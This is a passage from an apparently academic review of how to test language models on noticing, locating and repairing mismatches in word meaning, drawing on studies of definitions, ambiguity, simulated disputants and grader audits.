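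As the builder, GPT-5.4-mini handled long or ambiguous instructions fairly well. False and irrelevant instructions caused more trouble, for example when a director kept asking for changes to a wall that already matched its view. A stronger listener can make up for a speaker's unclear wording but not for wrong information.

### Inferring what a group agrees on

The building task began as a puzzle for people. In *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles*, Zhu, Bradford and colleagues (2026) recorded groups of four playing it with large Lego blocks and annotated ten of the recordings. They gave language models written descriptions of each group's speech, gestures and moves, and asked what the group had established as common ground, such as which block was on top of which.

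They compared the models' lists with lists produced by logical rules. Under these rules, people believe what they see, say and do, and a belief is shared once at least two people accept it. They measured the overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of items on both lists divided by the total length of the two lists. It is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. Averaged over nine groups and all their turns, it was 0.140 for Llama-3.2-3B, 0.115 for Qwen3-4B and 0.288 for GPT-5-mini, with GPT-5 filling in where GPT-5-mini gave no answer.

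These scores are low, but errors in the rules may partly explain them. Zhu and colleagues also used the rules to predict the finished structure, and the predictions had a Dice score of 0.369 against what the groups had built. Qwen3-4B scored 0.668 when it predicted the structure from the same annotations. A model's answer about what a group believes could therefore sometimes be right even when it differs from the answer the rules give.

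The tenth group never built the correct structure, although it kept trying for almost 54 minutes. The rules found very little common ground in this group, and the lists from Qwen3-4B and GPT matched the rules' list perfectly. Zhu and colleagues suggest that these models can detect when a group has no common ground. But a model that tends to list few beliefs would also match the rules' list here, and Qwen3-4B's list had nothing in common with the rules' list for three of the other nine groups. To tell the two explanations apart, a tester would need more groups that failed.

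The people in these recordings often noticed mismatches themselves. In an exchange that VanderHoeven and colleagues transcribe, one director says of a block, "The yellow that we have, for me it is showing green." Another says it isn't yellow. The builder asks about one block after another ("So this is green?", "This is yellow?"), and within half a minute they agree which block is which.

### Mismatches of reference, knowledge and definition

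The directors may have been looking at different blocks, or the colour may have looked different on their screens. They may also have meant different things by "yellow" and "green", with each placing the boundary at a different shade. The builder's questions would have helped in each case, but a test should keep these causes separate.

Abbaschian does this by distinguishing people who connect the same expression to different things, people who wrongly assume that the other knows something, and people who use a word without a shared definition. A practical way to tell these apart is to ask what would end the trouble:

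| Mismatch | Example | If both learn all the facts | If both adopt the same definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | The giver and the follower have different parked vans in mind | They discover the second van | Nothing changes, because they already mean the same by "parked van" |
| Knowledge | Anna and Ben both call any false statement a lie, but Ben thinks the train left at nine | They agree | Nothing changes |
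| Definition | Anna and Ben use "lie" differently | They still disagree | They agree |

Miller's example of an argument in a Dublin pub belongs in the first row. Aidan and Evan agree on what an election is, and they would stop arguing as soon as they said which state each of them meant. Their dispute can still count as verbal if the meaning of "the election" includes which election the speaker has in mind. But the example doesn't test whether a model can recognise two definitions of a word.

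All these tasks require some of the same skills. The model has to keep track of what each person believes or means, even when it has more information than either of them. It can't treat "okay" as proof that two people have understood the same thing, and it has to find a question that they would answer differently. Examples are "Where on your map is the van?" for the giver and the follower, and "Can an honest mistake be a lie?" for Anna and Ben. Abbaschian cites research on conversation which found that people organise repairs in largely the same way whatever caused the trouble.

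Other skills are specific to one kind of mismatch. The MapTask requires a model to track where things are and which of them each person can see. The train dispute requires it to think of a second sense of "lie" and to realise that more facts about the train won't help. Even GPT-5.4, a strong model, found a much larger share of the mismatches in definition on IoA-Suite than of mismatches like Aidan and Evan's. A score on the MapTask is therefore weak evidence of how a model would do on a verbal dispute.

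## Questions that depend on a definition the model has not seen

A contract requires a distributor to report any unauthorized use of the manufacturer's "Trademarks", which it defines elsewhere as the names listed in Exhibit A. If another company starts using a confusingly similar name that isn't on the list, the duty doesn't cover it, though a distributor who hadn't seen the definition would naturally assume that it did.

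Zengqing Wu and Chuan Xiao use this example in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, which tests language models on questions whose answers depend on a definition. GPT-5.6-terra answered incorrectly when it was given only the reporting clause, but correctly when it was also given the definition. Two employees who had read different parts of the contract could easily have an argument like Anna and Ben's.

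Whoever drafted the clause expected its readers to know the definitions. But software that answers questions about long documents often gives a model only a few passages. In Wu and Xiao's trials with contracts, these passages included the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time. A lawyer who saw the clause alone would at least notice the capital T, which usually marks a defined term in a contract, and look for the definition. A model likewise needs to recognise when a definition is missing, and to follow the definition when it has one.

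### Earlier tests of following a definition

Until recently, researchers mostly tested the first ability. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. In Redefine, one of the winning tasks, the model must answer a simple question about a symbol or word after the prompt gives it a new meaning. For example, the prompt redefines π as 462, and the model must give the first digit of π. The right answer is 4, and people agreed with the answer key on every question in a sample. In every family of models, the largest did worse than the smallest, and in more than half of the families it did no better than guessing. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) describes a similar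 problem with computer code. When a Python program swapped the names of two standard functions, models continued it as if the names still had their usual meanings.

Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Scale*, gave new values to 15 constants and 16 units of measurement and tested 19 models. They called an answer "anchored" if it would have been right under the usual value. The hardest version replaced each constant with a very different one and asked a question that took several steps. Llama 405B gave anchored answers to 8 of the 15 questions when it answered in its own words and to 14 when it chose from multiple options. The much smaller Llama 8B gave only three in either format. Letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason at length before it answered hardly helped.

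Some of these anchored answers may not be mistakes. One question asks for the Earth's surface area after redefining π. Redefining a symbol doesn't change the planet's size, so a model that states the usual area may have understood the redefinition. The easiest questions, such as the one about the first digit of π, don't have this problem. On those, Llama 405B gave no anchored answers when the constants received unrealistic values such as −10 for π, but four of the 15 answers it gave in its own words were anchored when one constant replaced another.

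The strongest current models have nearly solved the original task. When Wu and Xiao reused all 1,244 Redefine questions, GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of them and GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0%. With the redefinition removed, both models went back to the usual meaning about 98% of the time, so they were not just choosing the odder answer. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed the new meaning on only 63.0%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two answers. Checking this ability first therefore still matters for cheaper models.

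A model may also follow a definition at first and then drop it. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, by telling it to interpret one word as another, using 870 pairs of words. For instance, if "letter" is to mean "mouse", the sentence "The cat chased the tiny gray ..." should end with "letter". The instruction raised the average probability of the instructed word from 0% to 59%. But a single ordinary sentence about a mouse after the instruction made "mouse" the more likely ending again. A model playing Ben could drop his assigned definition in the same way.

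### Answering without the definition

Wu and Xiao wanted to know what happens when the definition isn't there to follow. They used four sets of multiple-choice questions, each with four options:

| Question set | Source of the definitions | Model | Questions | Errors without definition | Errors with definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Made-up vocabulary for a trading desk and a restaurant group | GPT-6-astra | 456 | 18.2% | 1.8% |
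| Contracts | Commercial contracts | GPT-5.6-terra | 1,500 | 21.3% | 16.0% |
| Reddit | Glossaries of 35 online communities | GPT-6-astra | 1,391 | 14.6% | 11.9% |
| Exchange | Documentation of a cryptocurrency exchange | GPT-6-astra | 379 | 16.9% | 13.5% |

The contract sample overrepresents hard questions. Wu and Xiao estimate that GPT-5.6-terra would get 13.2% of all 6,529 contract questions wrong without the definition. The "Trademarks" question is among the very hardest, so it illustrates the problem but isn't typical.

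Language models drafted most of the questions and answers, and nobody has checked most of the answer keys. Wu and Xiao treat the Reddit and exchange results as exploratory because those sources often allow more than one answer. The synthetic set is the most useful for a test author, since Wu and Xiao decided what each word would mean before they generated any text. Some are familiar words with a new meaning, some are invented, and some keep their usual meaning. Without the definitions, the models made these shares of errors:

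| Kind of word | GPT-6-astra | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar word with a new meaning | 36.5% | 44.2% |
| Invented word | 12.7% | 25.3% |
| Familiar word in its usual sense | 4.2% | 14.8% |

GPT-6-astra made almost three times as many errors on the redefined words as on the invented words, even though the models had never seen the invented words. The models did better on the invented words than random guessing, which would give 75% errors, so they must have worked out a good deal about those words from the questions and passages. They had the same kind of evidence for the redefined words, but they already knew a different meaning for each, which probably explains the extra errors. The comparison isn't perfect, because each kind of word had its own questions and some may have been harder for other reasons.

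These error rates don't directly measure whether a model notices that a definition is missing, because the models had to choose an answer and couldn't ask for the definition or decline. A model that strongly suspected a special meaning for "Trademarks" would still have had to guess what it was. Wu and Xiao acknowledge that they have only indirect evidence about noticing, from how consistent and confident the answers were.

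### Why repeated answers and confidence give little warning

A model that is unsure what a word means might give different answers when asked the same question several times. In a test by Wu and Xiao, DeepSeek V4 Flash's first answers to 229 of 761 synthetic questions were wrong. They then drew ten more answers to each question with some randomness. On 93 of the 229, all ten repeated the same wrong answer. A majority vote among the ten still left 142 wrong. For redefined words, 65% of the errors remained after the vote, compared with 43% for words in their usual sense.

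Asking again doesn't help much because the model has the same passage and the same knowledge each time. If the usual meaning makes one option look clearly right, the model will keep choosing it. Its answers will vary if it is undecided between two readings, but not if it has considered only one.

Stated confidence has the same weakness. A model can be quite sure that an option fits its reading of "Trademarks" without having asked whether that reading is correct. Wu and Xiao measured how well such signals separate right answers from wrong ones with a statistic called AUROC. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the results were:

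| Kind of word | Disagreement among ten answers | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar word with a new meaning | 0.557 | 0.463 |
| Invented word | 0.641 | 0.715 |
| Familiar word in its usual sense | 0.603 | 0.644 |

The model's confidence was a moderately good guide for invented words, where it presumably reflected to some degree that the model was guessing. For redefined words, neither signal was reliably better than chance.

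Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, found something similar when models were given the wrong definition. They asked nine older models to label online messages as toxic, hateful or offensive, and sometimes swapped in a definition written for a different collection of messages. The most harmful swap reduced accuracy from 82.0% to 76.4%, but average stated confidence was 88.5%, about the same as the 88.1% with the right definition. Casanova and colleagues conclude that stated confidence reflects how sure a model is given the definition, not whether that definition is the right one to use.

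A second model may not catch the error either. DeepSeek V4 Flash also missed 78% of the synthetic questions that GPT-6-astra got wrong. If the two models' errors were unrelated, the overlap would have been 29%. Models trained on similar text are likely to learn the same usual meanings of words.

An unusual use of a word might be a better warning than any of these signals. Goworek and Dubossarsky tested this by leaving out their instruction and showing the model only an odd sentence, such as one in which a letter eats crumbs. This hardly changed how the model completed the next sentence. The result shows that the model didn't take "letter" to mean "mouse", but it could still have detected that the sentence was strange, since they didn't ask it about that.

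### Why the source's definition helps and the model's own does not

Since the models gave so little warning, Wu and Xiao tried supplying a definition for every question. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered the 761 synthetic questions under four conditions:

| What the model received | Accuracy | Errors fixed | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No definition | 0.699 | – | – |
| The source's own definition | 0.966 | 209 | 6 |
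| A short explanation that a model wrote from the source | 0.949 | 196 | 6 |
| DeepSeek's own explanation, written without the source | 0.708 | 86 | 79 |

In the last condition, DeepSeek was told only which field the term came from and had to explain the term before using it. This might have led to more careful answers, but it couldn't supply a fact the model didn't have. The explanation changed many answers, but it made almost as many worse as it improved.

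Some of the improvement from the source's definition could have come from matching words, because the right option often repeated words from the definition. Wu and Xiao therefore looked separately at 180 questions on which simple word matching didn't single out an option for any of the three texts. Accuracy still rose from 0.617 to 0.911 with the source's definition, and fell to 0.544 with DeepSeek's own explanation.

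Questions about real contracts were harder. GPT-5.6-terra got 320 of the 1,500 sampled questions wrong. When it was given the contract's definition, it corrected 163 of these errors but made 83 new ones. A definition often depends on something else in the document. For example, a reader who knows that "Trademarks" means the names in Exhibit A can't tell whether a particular name is covered without seeing the exhibit. For one question that Wu and Xiao checked, the contract's publisher had blacked out the exhibit.

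### Using these results in a planted dispute

A test that uses only invented words will probably overestimate how well models detect mismatches in meaning. Invented words are obviously undefined, so they don't test whether a model will wrongly default to the usual meaning of a familiar word. Real misunderstandings mostly involve familiar words, so most test items should too.

The same dispute can be written with a familiar word and with an invented one. In the dispute between the two railway offices about whether a train was "late", a second version can replace "late" with "dax" and keep both definitions. If a model identifies the difference in meaning in the second version but not the first, the familiar meaning of "late" probably caused the failure. This also avoids the weakness in Wu and Xiao's comparison, which used different questions for different kinds of word.

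The train dispute about "lie" may be easier than either version because both senses of the word are in the dictionary, so a model can recall the second one if it checks for other meanings. Without seeing the contract's definition, a model could not infer that the contract limits "Trademarks" to a particular list.

A small model can help choose the hardest questions. Wu and Xiao gave Qwen2.5-7B each question without the definition and recorded how little probability it assigned to the right answer. This score predicted DeepSeek V4 Flash's errors with an AUROC of 0.848. It worked even better for words in their usual sense, with an AUROC of 0.921, so it measures general difficulty and can't identify which questions involve a missed meaning. Test writers can find those by giving the tested model the definition and seeing which errors disappear.

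Wu and Xiao's questions involve a single reader, not a dispute. They show how a model can miss a mismatch in meaning because it assumes the usual one, but they don't show that it would misdiagnose a dispute. The reporting clause alone gives the model no reason to doubt the usual meaning, but two people contradicting each other about the "Trademarks" would. A model that gets the contract question wrong might therefore still work out why two people disagree.

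An easy test could involve two employees, one who has read only the reporting clause and one who has also read the definition. They would argue about whether to report the similar name, without either mentioning Exhibit A. The author would then ask the model what has gone wrong, and separately ask it the original question about the clause. A second test could keep the single reader but let the model request one definition before it answers. Half of the questions should use words in their usual sense, as controls.

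## Scoring whether a model notices, locates and repairs the mismatch

Suppose a model reads the dispute about Sue's timetable and replies, "You two seem to mean different things here." That is true and deserves some credit, but Anna and Ben still don't know which word is causing the trouble or what to do about it. Three separate scores show how far a reply gets:

| Score | What earns it | A reply that falls short |
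|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Saying that the parties may mean different things | "There's been some confusion about the train." |
| Locating | Naming the key term and giving both senses, each matched to the right party | "It depends on what you mean by 'lie'." |
| Repairing | Proposing something that would end the dispute | "Try to see each other's point of view." |

A model can show that it has noticed the mismatch without stating it explicitly. If it asks Anna and Ben whether an honest mistake can be a lie, that question should count as noticing.

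A fair rule is to accept any pair of senses that would lead Anna and Ben to say what they said, even if the senses differ slightly from the assigned definitions. For example, a model might say that Ben uses "lie" only for statements meant to deceive, when his assigned definition requires only that the speaker believes the statement to be false. This answer passes because nothing in the dialogue distinguishes the two definitions. A reply that swaps Anna's and Ben's senses fails, because Anna would have no reason to call Sue's statement a lie under Ben's definition.

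The noticing score is a hit rate, so it means little without the false-alarm rate on the control disputes.

### Counting the scores

Suppose Model C reads 100 verbal disputes. It flags 80, locates the term in 60 of those, and repairs 30 of those. Model D flags only 40 but does better afterwards:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | 80 of 100 (80%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Located, out of those noticed | 60 of 80 (75%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
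| Repaired, out of those located | 30 of 60 (50%) | 30 of 36 (83%) |
| All three, out of all disputes | 30% | 30% |

The last row is the product of the three rates above it. For Model C, 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.30.

The overall rate measures how often a model would help a user, and by that measure the two models are equally useful. Developers can use the conditional rates to decide what to improve. If Model C noticed every dispute and its other rates stayed the same, its overall rate would rise only to 37.5%, whereas raising its repair rate from 50% to 75% would bring it to 45%. Model D would reach 75% if it noticed every dispute.

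Conditional rates are a poor way to rank models because each model has a different set of disputes left at each stage. Model D's 83% comes from the 36 disputes it had already noticed and located, which were probably the easy ones. To compare repairs fairly, a tester can give both models the key term and its two senses for all 100 disputes and ask only for a repair.

The later rates are also calculated from fewer disputes. Thirty repairs out of 60 are compatible with a true rate from about 38% to 62%, so a tester who is interested in the repair rate should start with several hundred disputes.

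### Finding the word without separating its senses

The locating score asks for both senses because a model can pick the right word and still miss what divides the parties. The clearest evidence comes from IoA-Suite. Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether finding ambiguous phrases was enough to solve it. They had each model choose the four expressions in a dialogue that were most open to interpretation and then write multiple-choice questions about them. The results, in percent, were:

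| Model | Overlap between chosen and planted expressions | F1 when starting from ambiguous expressions | F1 with ordinary probe questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 43.8 | 9.7 | 49.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.0 | 39.9 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | – | 12.7 | 28.0 |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found the planted expressions about equally often, but Gemini's F1 was four times as high. A rough calculation shows how much each model lost after finding an expression. A human-checked sample of 60 dialogues had four planted mismatches per dialogue on average. If a model chose four expressions per dialogue and its questions worked every time the expression was a planted one, its F1 would be close to its overlap. Gemini reached about four-fifths of that level, and GPT-5.4 less than a quarter.

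Liu and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the answer options. GPT-5.4 often listed general senses of an expression, and both people's interpretations fell under the same one. A similar mistake in the train dispute would be to ask whether "lie" means telling someone something untrue, leaving out something important, or exaggerating. The word is right, but Anna and Ben would both choose the first sense.

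GPT-5.4 also merged senses in one of its ordinary probe questions. In the conversation about insider-trading alerts, the product manager and the data scientist agree to "refresh the graph". She means running the existing process again on recent data, and he means changing how the process builds the graph. GPT-5.4 asked which of these they expected but added "both" as a third option, and each of them chose it. IoA-Prober-8B asked about the same phrase without that option and got different answers.

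GPT-5.4 can tell a phrase's senses apart, since it did far better when it wrote questions in the usual way. It seems to do worse when it starts by listing what the phrase could mean in general, instead of asking what the two people in the dispute would mean by it. It did worse still when it wrote questions about the four phrases with the most dictionary senses, with an F1 of 2.2%.

IoA-Prober-8B, which was trained from Qwen3-8B, found 451 mismatches that Qwen3-8B had missed. In 206 of these cases, Qwen3-8B had never asked about the phrase. In the other 245, it had asked about the right phrase, but its question hadn't revealed the mismatch.

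A model can also notice an ambiguity without locating it. In *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 900 ambiguous Chinese sentences and asked models to detect the ambiguity, find its source, list the possible meanings and rewrite the sentence once for each meaning. One sentence left open who cried. The model correctly said it was ambiguous, but then asked why the person was crying.

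In another test, eight open models listed the meanings of each sentence, with and without a hint that the sentence was ambiguous. The hint changed their F1 by between −2.6 and +1.0 points. With worked examples in the prompt, it helped six of the eight, but by less than four points. DeepSeek-R1, the best of them, found only about 40% of the meanings. The marking may have been strict, since no model matched the full list for any sentence, and these models are now old. Still, the result suggests that telling a model "Anna and Ben mean different things" would not help it much to locate the difference.

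### Testing a repair on the parties

Trying a proposed repair on parties who hold the assigned definitions tests it more directly than having a grader judge whether it sounds sensible.

Suppose the model proposes to replace "lie" with two terms, as in Chalmers's subscript gambit. A lie₁ is any false statement, and a lie₂ is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. The tester then gives another model Anna's and Ben's definitions and the shared facts, and has it respond as each of them to sentences that use the new terms. It helps to include Tom's brother Max, who tried to send Tom to the wrong platform but accidentally told him the truth.

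| Sentence | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| What Sue told Tom was a lie | Accepts | Rejects |
| What Sue told Tom was a lie₁ | Accepts | Accepts |
| What Sue told Tom was a lie₂ | Rejects | Rejects |
| What Max told Tom was a lie | Rejects | Accepts |
| What Max told Tom was a lie₁ | Rejects | Rejects |
| What Max told Tom was a lie₂ | Accepts | Accepts |

The repair succeeds if Anna and Ben now agree on each of the new sentences.

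Agreement on the new terms isn't enough, because Anna and Ben already agree on all the facts and will agree on almost any clear sentence that doesn't contain "lie". If the model had defined lie₂ as an exaggeration, they would both say that Sue's statement wasn't one, and the useless repair would pass. The new terms must also reproduce the old verdicts, so Anna's verdicts on "lie" should match the verdicts on lie₁ in both cases, and Ben's should match those on lie₂. Defining lie₂ as an exaggeration fails this check because Ben says that Max lied, and Max didn't exaggerate.

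For the same reason, the repair must include both new sentences. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) points out that a model asked to rephrase an ambiguous question tends to pick one reading and write only that one. If a model rewrites Anna's sentence as "What Sue told Tom was wrong", Ben will agree, but he won't learn why he and Anna were arguing.

The players also need checking. Before the repair, they should disagree about the original sentence. If they don't, the model playing Anna has probably dropped her definition, and any later agreement isn't evidence that the repair worked. They should still disagree after a useless repair, such as being told to respect each other's opinions. The subscripts may cause trouble if a player reads "lie₁" as the ordinary word, so the test is worth repeating with "false" and "insincere" instead.

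Simulated parties can at least be consistent. Liu and colleagues had Gemini-3-Flash answer 173 questions five times for each of two participants, and about 97% of its answers matched the most common one. Shuffling the questions and options rarely changed whether the participants' answers differed. But those participants had detailed private notes. A model playing Anna can also be consistently wrong about how she would use a word.

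The tester should question Anna and Ben separately, because if they talk first, one may simply give in. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) had model agents complete factual statements, such as one about the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. Three scripted peers then gave the same wrong answer, and between 8% and 90% of the agents switched to it, depending on the model. In three of the four models, the agents that switched still showed clear internal traces of the country behind their original answer. Ni and Zou don't call these traces beliefs, but they conclude that stated agreement can overstate real agreement.

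What an agent can see also affects its behavior. Hiding an agent's own earlier answer from it raised the share of Qwen3.5-4B agents that gave in from 8% to 89%. A tester should therefore start a new conversation for each party and show every party the same material.

### Other repairs

Anna and Ben only want to know whether they disagree about Sue, so separating the senses is enough for them. People who have to keep using the word may need something else.

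For example, if the two railway offices that define "late" differently have to publish one figure for late trains, the best repair is to adopt one definition. The repair works if both offices then give the same verdict on the original sentence and still accept the same facts. An office that switches to the ten-minute definition should stop calling the six-minute train late but still say the train was six minutes behind.

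Adopting a definition is acceptable only if the reply makes the choice explicit. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a model that silently chooses different conceptions of "equality" for different users, who then misunderstand each other because each assumes the others share theirs. If Anna and Ben each asked a chatbot in private what a lie is, it could give them different definitions and create the same dispute that the tester planted.

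A reply can also sound fair while taking a side. *Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) gave models two opposing roles with equal authority, such as a buyer and a seller, and scored which one each answer favoured. Of the answers that looked like compromises, 35% still leaned towards one role. Similarly, a reply that says "Ben is using the word properly and Anna is using it loosely" names both senses but implies that Anna should give way, which nothing in the item supports.

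Looking up common usage is the right repair when the parties intend to follow it and one of them is mistaken, as with the German speaker who misread "billion". It is also right when something depends on a word's public meaning. Chalmers cites a Monty Python sketch in which a customer who has paid five pounds for an argument complains that he is getting only contradiction. Distinguishing two senses of "argument" would not tell him whether he got what he paid for. For the contract about "Trademarks", the right repair is to check the contract's own definition.

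A dictionary lists both senses of the noun "lie", so it can't settle which of Anna and Ben is right, but it could show each of them that the other's usage is normal English. The answer key should accept consulting a dictionary as a repair only if the model reports both senses, not just the more common one.

A question to the parties can be a good first step, especially when the transcript doesn't show what they mean, but it has to be specific. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of programming assistants, describes three ways of mishandling an ambiguous term, none of which should earn credit for a repair. The assistant may silently assume one meaning, invent a requirement that settles the matter, or ask something like "Can you provide more details?" without saying which details are missing.

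Liu and colleagues have some evidence that specific questions work better than a general request to look for disagreements. Teams of GPT-5.4 agents solved 66.2% of HiddenBench problems through discussion alone. Asking them to look for any remaining disagreements made no real difference (65.4%), but specific questions from IoA-Prober-8B raised the rate to 73.8%, a gain of about five problems out of 65. The content of the questions also mattered. In teams of Qwen3-8B agents, questions from untrained Qwen3-8B prompted further discussion as often as IoA-Prober-8B's did, but raised the success rate by only 3.1 points.

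Asking the parties a question only starts a repair, so a tester should send their answers back to the model and score what it does next. If Anna answers that an honest mistake can be a lie and Ben answers that it can't, the model should be able to explain their dispute.

### Scoring a partly verbal dispute

In the partly verbal version of the train dispute, Anna and Ben define "lie" differently and also disagree about whether Sue knew the right time. If they replace "lie" with the two new terms, they both accept that Sue's statement was a lie₁, because they know the train left at ten. But Anna thinks it was also a lie₂, and Ben doesn't.

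This is the right result, because the remaining disagreement is the residual dispute, which no change of wording should remove. If the test required agreement on every sentence, a good repair would fail here, and a bad one, such as persuading Anna without evidence that Sue was sincere, would pass. The answer key should instead list the verdict each party should give on each new sentence. For a partly verbal dispute, that means agreement on lie₁ and disagreement on lie₂.

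The model should also say how to address the disagreement that remains, in this case by asking Sue which timetable she used. In an example from Chalmers, two philosophers distinguish freedom₁, the ability to do what one wants, from freedom₂, the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices. They may still disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂.

A simple way to score these items is to give one mark for the difference in meaning and another for the residual dispute.

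### Asking directly, asking for help and using probe questions

All three scores depend on how the tester asks. A leading question points to the mismatch, so it can't test whether the model would notice it unprompted. An open request for help tests all three abilities, but a model may notice the mismatch and not mention it.

Three studies of related problems found large gaps of this kind. In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models contradictory instructions, such as to write an email of exactly five sentences and at least ten. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) used questions with several possible answers, such as "Who played Annie?", where the answer depends on the film. Lee and colleagues used their opposing roles.

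| Study and models | When asked about the problem directly | When just given the task |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | F1 of 87.3% at detecting a contradiction | Alerted the user in 45% of cases |
| He and colleagues, GPT-4o | F1 of 84.9% | Answered without comment in 97.5% of cases |
| Su and Cardie, ten older models | Often recognised 60–80% of ambiguous questions | Asked for clarification at most about 5% of the time |
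| Lee and colleagues, five small and mid-sized models | Raised the conflict in 96% of answers | Raised it in 50% of answers, and said outright that the roles were incompatible in 7% |

The middle column probably overstates the models' ability. Lee and colleagues used only opposing roles, so a model that reported tension in every case would score well. Su and Cardie included clear questions, and most models wrongly labelled many of them ambiguous. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, correctly classifying roughly 90% of the clear questions but only 15% to 27% of the ambiguous ones.

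The last column may be too pessimistic for disputes. A model can write an email or name an actress while ignoring the problem, but it can't help Anna and Ben without saying something about their disagreement. Nobody has measured the gap for verbal disputes. A tester can measure it by making the open request first and asking the direct question in a new conversation, so that the hint doesn't affect the first answer.

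Probe questions worked better than direct prompting on IoA-Suite, but they need to be adapted for disputes. The participants in IoA-Suite believe they agree, so different answers reveal a disagreement they hadn't noticed. Anna and Ben already disagree, so their different answers to "Did Sue tell Tom a lie?" would reveal nothing new.

A useful probe question therefore has to fix the facts. If Anna and Ben are asked "Can an honest mistake be a lie?", they can disagree only about the meaning of "lie". The control dispute, in which they share Ben's definition but disagree about what Sue knew, provides a check, since both should then answer no. A question identifies the difference in meaning if they answer it differently in the verbal dispute but the same way in the control. "Did Sue do what a liar does?" fails this test because it only restates the dispute, so they would answer it differently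 in both versions.

The model could ask a good probe question, such as the one about honest mistakes, by luck and without understanding the answers. Asking it to predict what Anna and Ben will each say, before they answer, would test its understanding.

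## Checking the answer key and the graders

The answer key for the train dispute records what the writer planned, but a model reads only the finished dialogue. The writer may have dropped the mismatch, for instance by cutting Ben's remarks about what Sue believed. The dialogue may also reveal the mismatch, if Ben says nobody can lie by accident. Or it may add another disagreement, if Anna says Sue should have checked the date and Ben says nobody does. The key would read "wholly verbal dispute" in every case, so someone has to compare it with the dialogue.

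### Five checks, in order

The first check is to have two or three people diagnose the dialogue blind, because nobody can do this after seeing the key. They read it mixed in with control disputes and write down what has gone wrong. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests reviewers on answers with a planted fault, and counts a catch only if the reviewer objects to that fault. This is a good rule for comparing the readers' answers with the key too. A reader who writes "they're talking past each other" hasn't confirmed that Anna and Ben mean different things by "lie". If the readers think the two are arguing about carelessness, the author should rewrite the dialogue. If they say they can't tell, the author should record that in the key.

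In the second check, the same readers look for residual disputes. They now see the definitions and the shared facts, and list everything Anna and Ben still seem to disagree about that can be stated without the word "lie". The author did this before writing the dialogue, but is likely to look only for the disagreements that came to mind then.

Next, a model from a different family than the one that wrote the dialogues diagnoses every item without seeing the key. Models tend to rate their own family's writing highly, and a model from the same family may also make the same assumptions about what a word means. When the diagnosis differs from the key, a person should look at the item again.

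The fourth check uses baselines that ought to fail. In the matched versions of the train dispute, Ben's lines are the same whether the dispute is verbal or substantive, so a model that sees only his lines should do no better than chance. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao tried another baseline, a rule that picks the answer option sharing the largest fraction of its words with a short explanation of the term. It found the right option for 68.6% of the synthetic questions, compared with 6.7% when they shuffled the explanations among the terms. A model given the explanation could therefore have answered many questions by matching words, although the explanations also helped on questions where the rule didn't work.

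Finally, the tester reruns each item with small changes, such as swapping Anna's and Ben's names, having Ben speak first, or replacing the train with a dentist's appointment. The right diagnosis stays the same, so a model that changes its answer was probably relying on something irrelevant. Each reworded dialogue is a new one, so it has to go through the first two checks again.

### An audit of IoA-Suite

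GPT-5.4 both wrote and judged the IoA-Suite conversations, and Liu and colleagues kept only those that got full marks. To check whether GPT-5.4 had scored its own conversations too generously, they had Gemini 3.1 Pro rescore the test set. Two PhD students also scored 60 of its 300 dialogues, after practising together on five others. The table gives average scores for those 60 dialogues, which contain 240 planted mismatches.

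| Criterion | Maximum, which GPT-5.4 had given | Gemini 3.1 Pro | PhD students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicitness: the other speaker would assume agreement | 3 | 2.77 | 2.45 |
| Naturalness: it could pass for a real meeting | 3 | 2.60 | 2.39 |
| Subtlety: even a careful participant wouldn't ask | 3 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| Coverage: every planted phrase appears | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Gemini and the students differed most on implicitness, where a score of 2 means a careful listener might have stopped to ask what the speaker meant. GPT-5.4 had passed these dialogues as perfect, but if the students gave only 2s and 3s, 55% of their ratings were 2s. Gemini came closer to the students but was still more generous, so using a judge from another model family reduces the leniency but doesn't remove it.

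Liu and colleagues conclude that the students' ratings support the quality of the dialogues, and on most criteria they do. But Gemini's agreement with the students is weaker evidence than it looks. Gemini was always within one point of the students on implicitness. The scale runs only from 1 to 3, so a judge that gave every dialogue a 2 would always be within one point too. Gemini was within half a point on 73.3% of the dialogues. Liu and colleagues averaged the two students' scores and don't report how well the students agreed with each other.

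More importantly, nobody tried to identify the mismatches from the conversations alone. The students rated mismatches already written out for them, and a mismatch is much easier to believe in once someone has explained it. Perfect coverage shows only that the planted phrase appears in the dialogue. Anna could say "lie" in every line and still have slipped into Ben's sense of the word. The criteria also don't include a check for extra mismatches, so these are found only if a probe question happens to reveal one.

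### Consistent answers and correct answers

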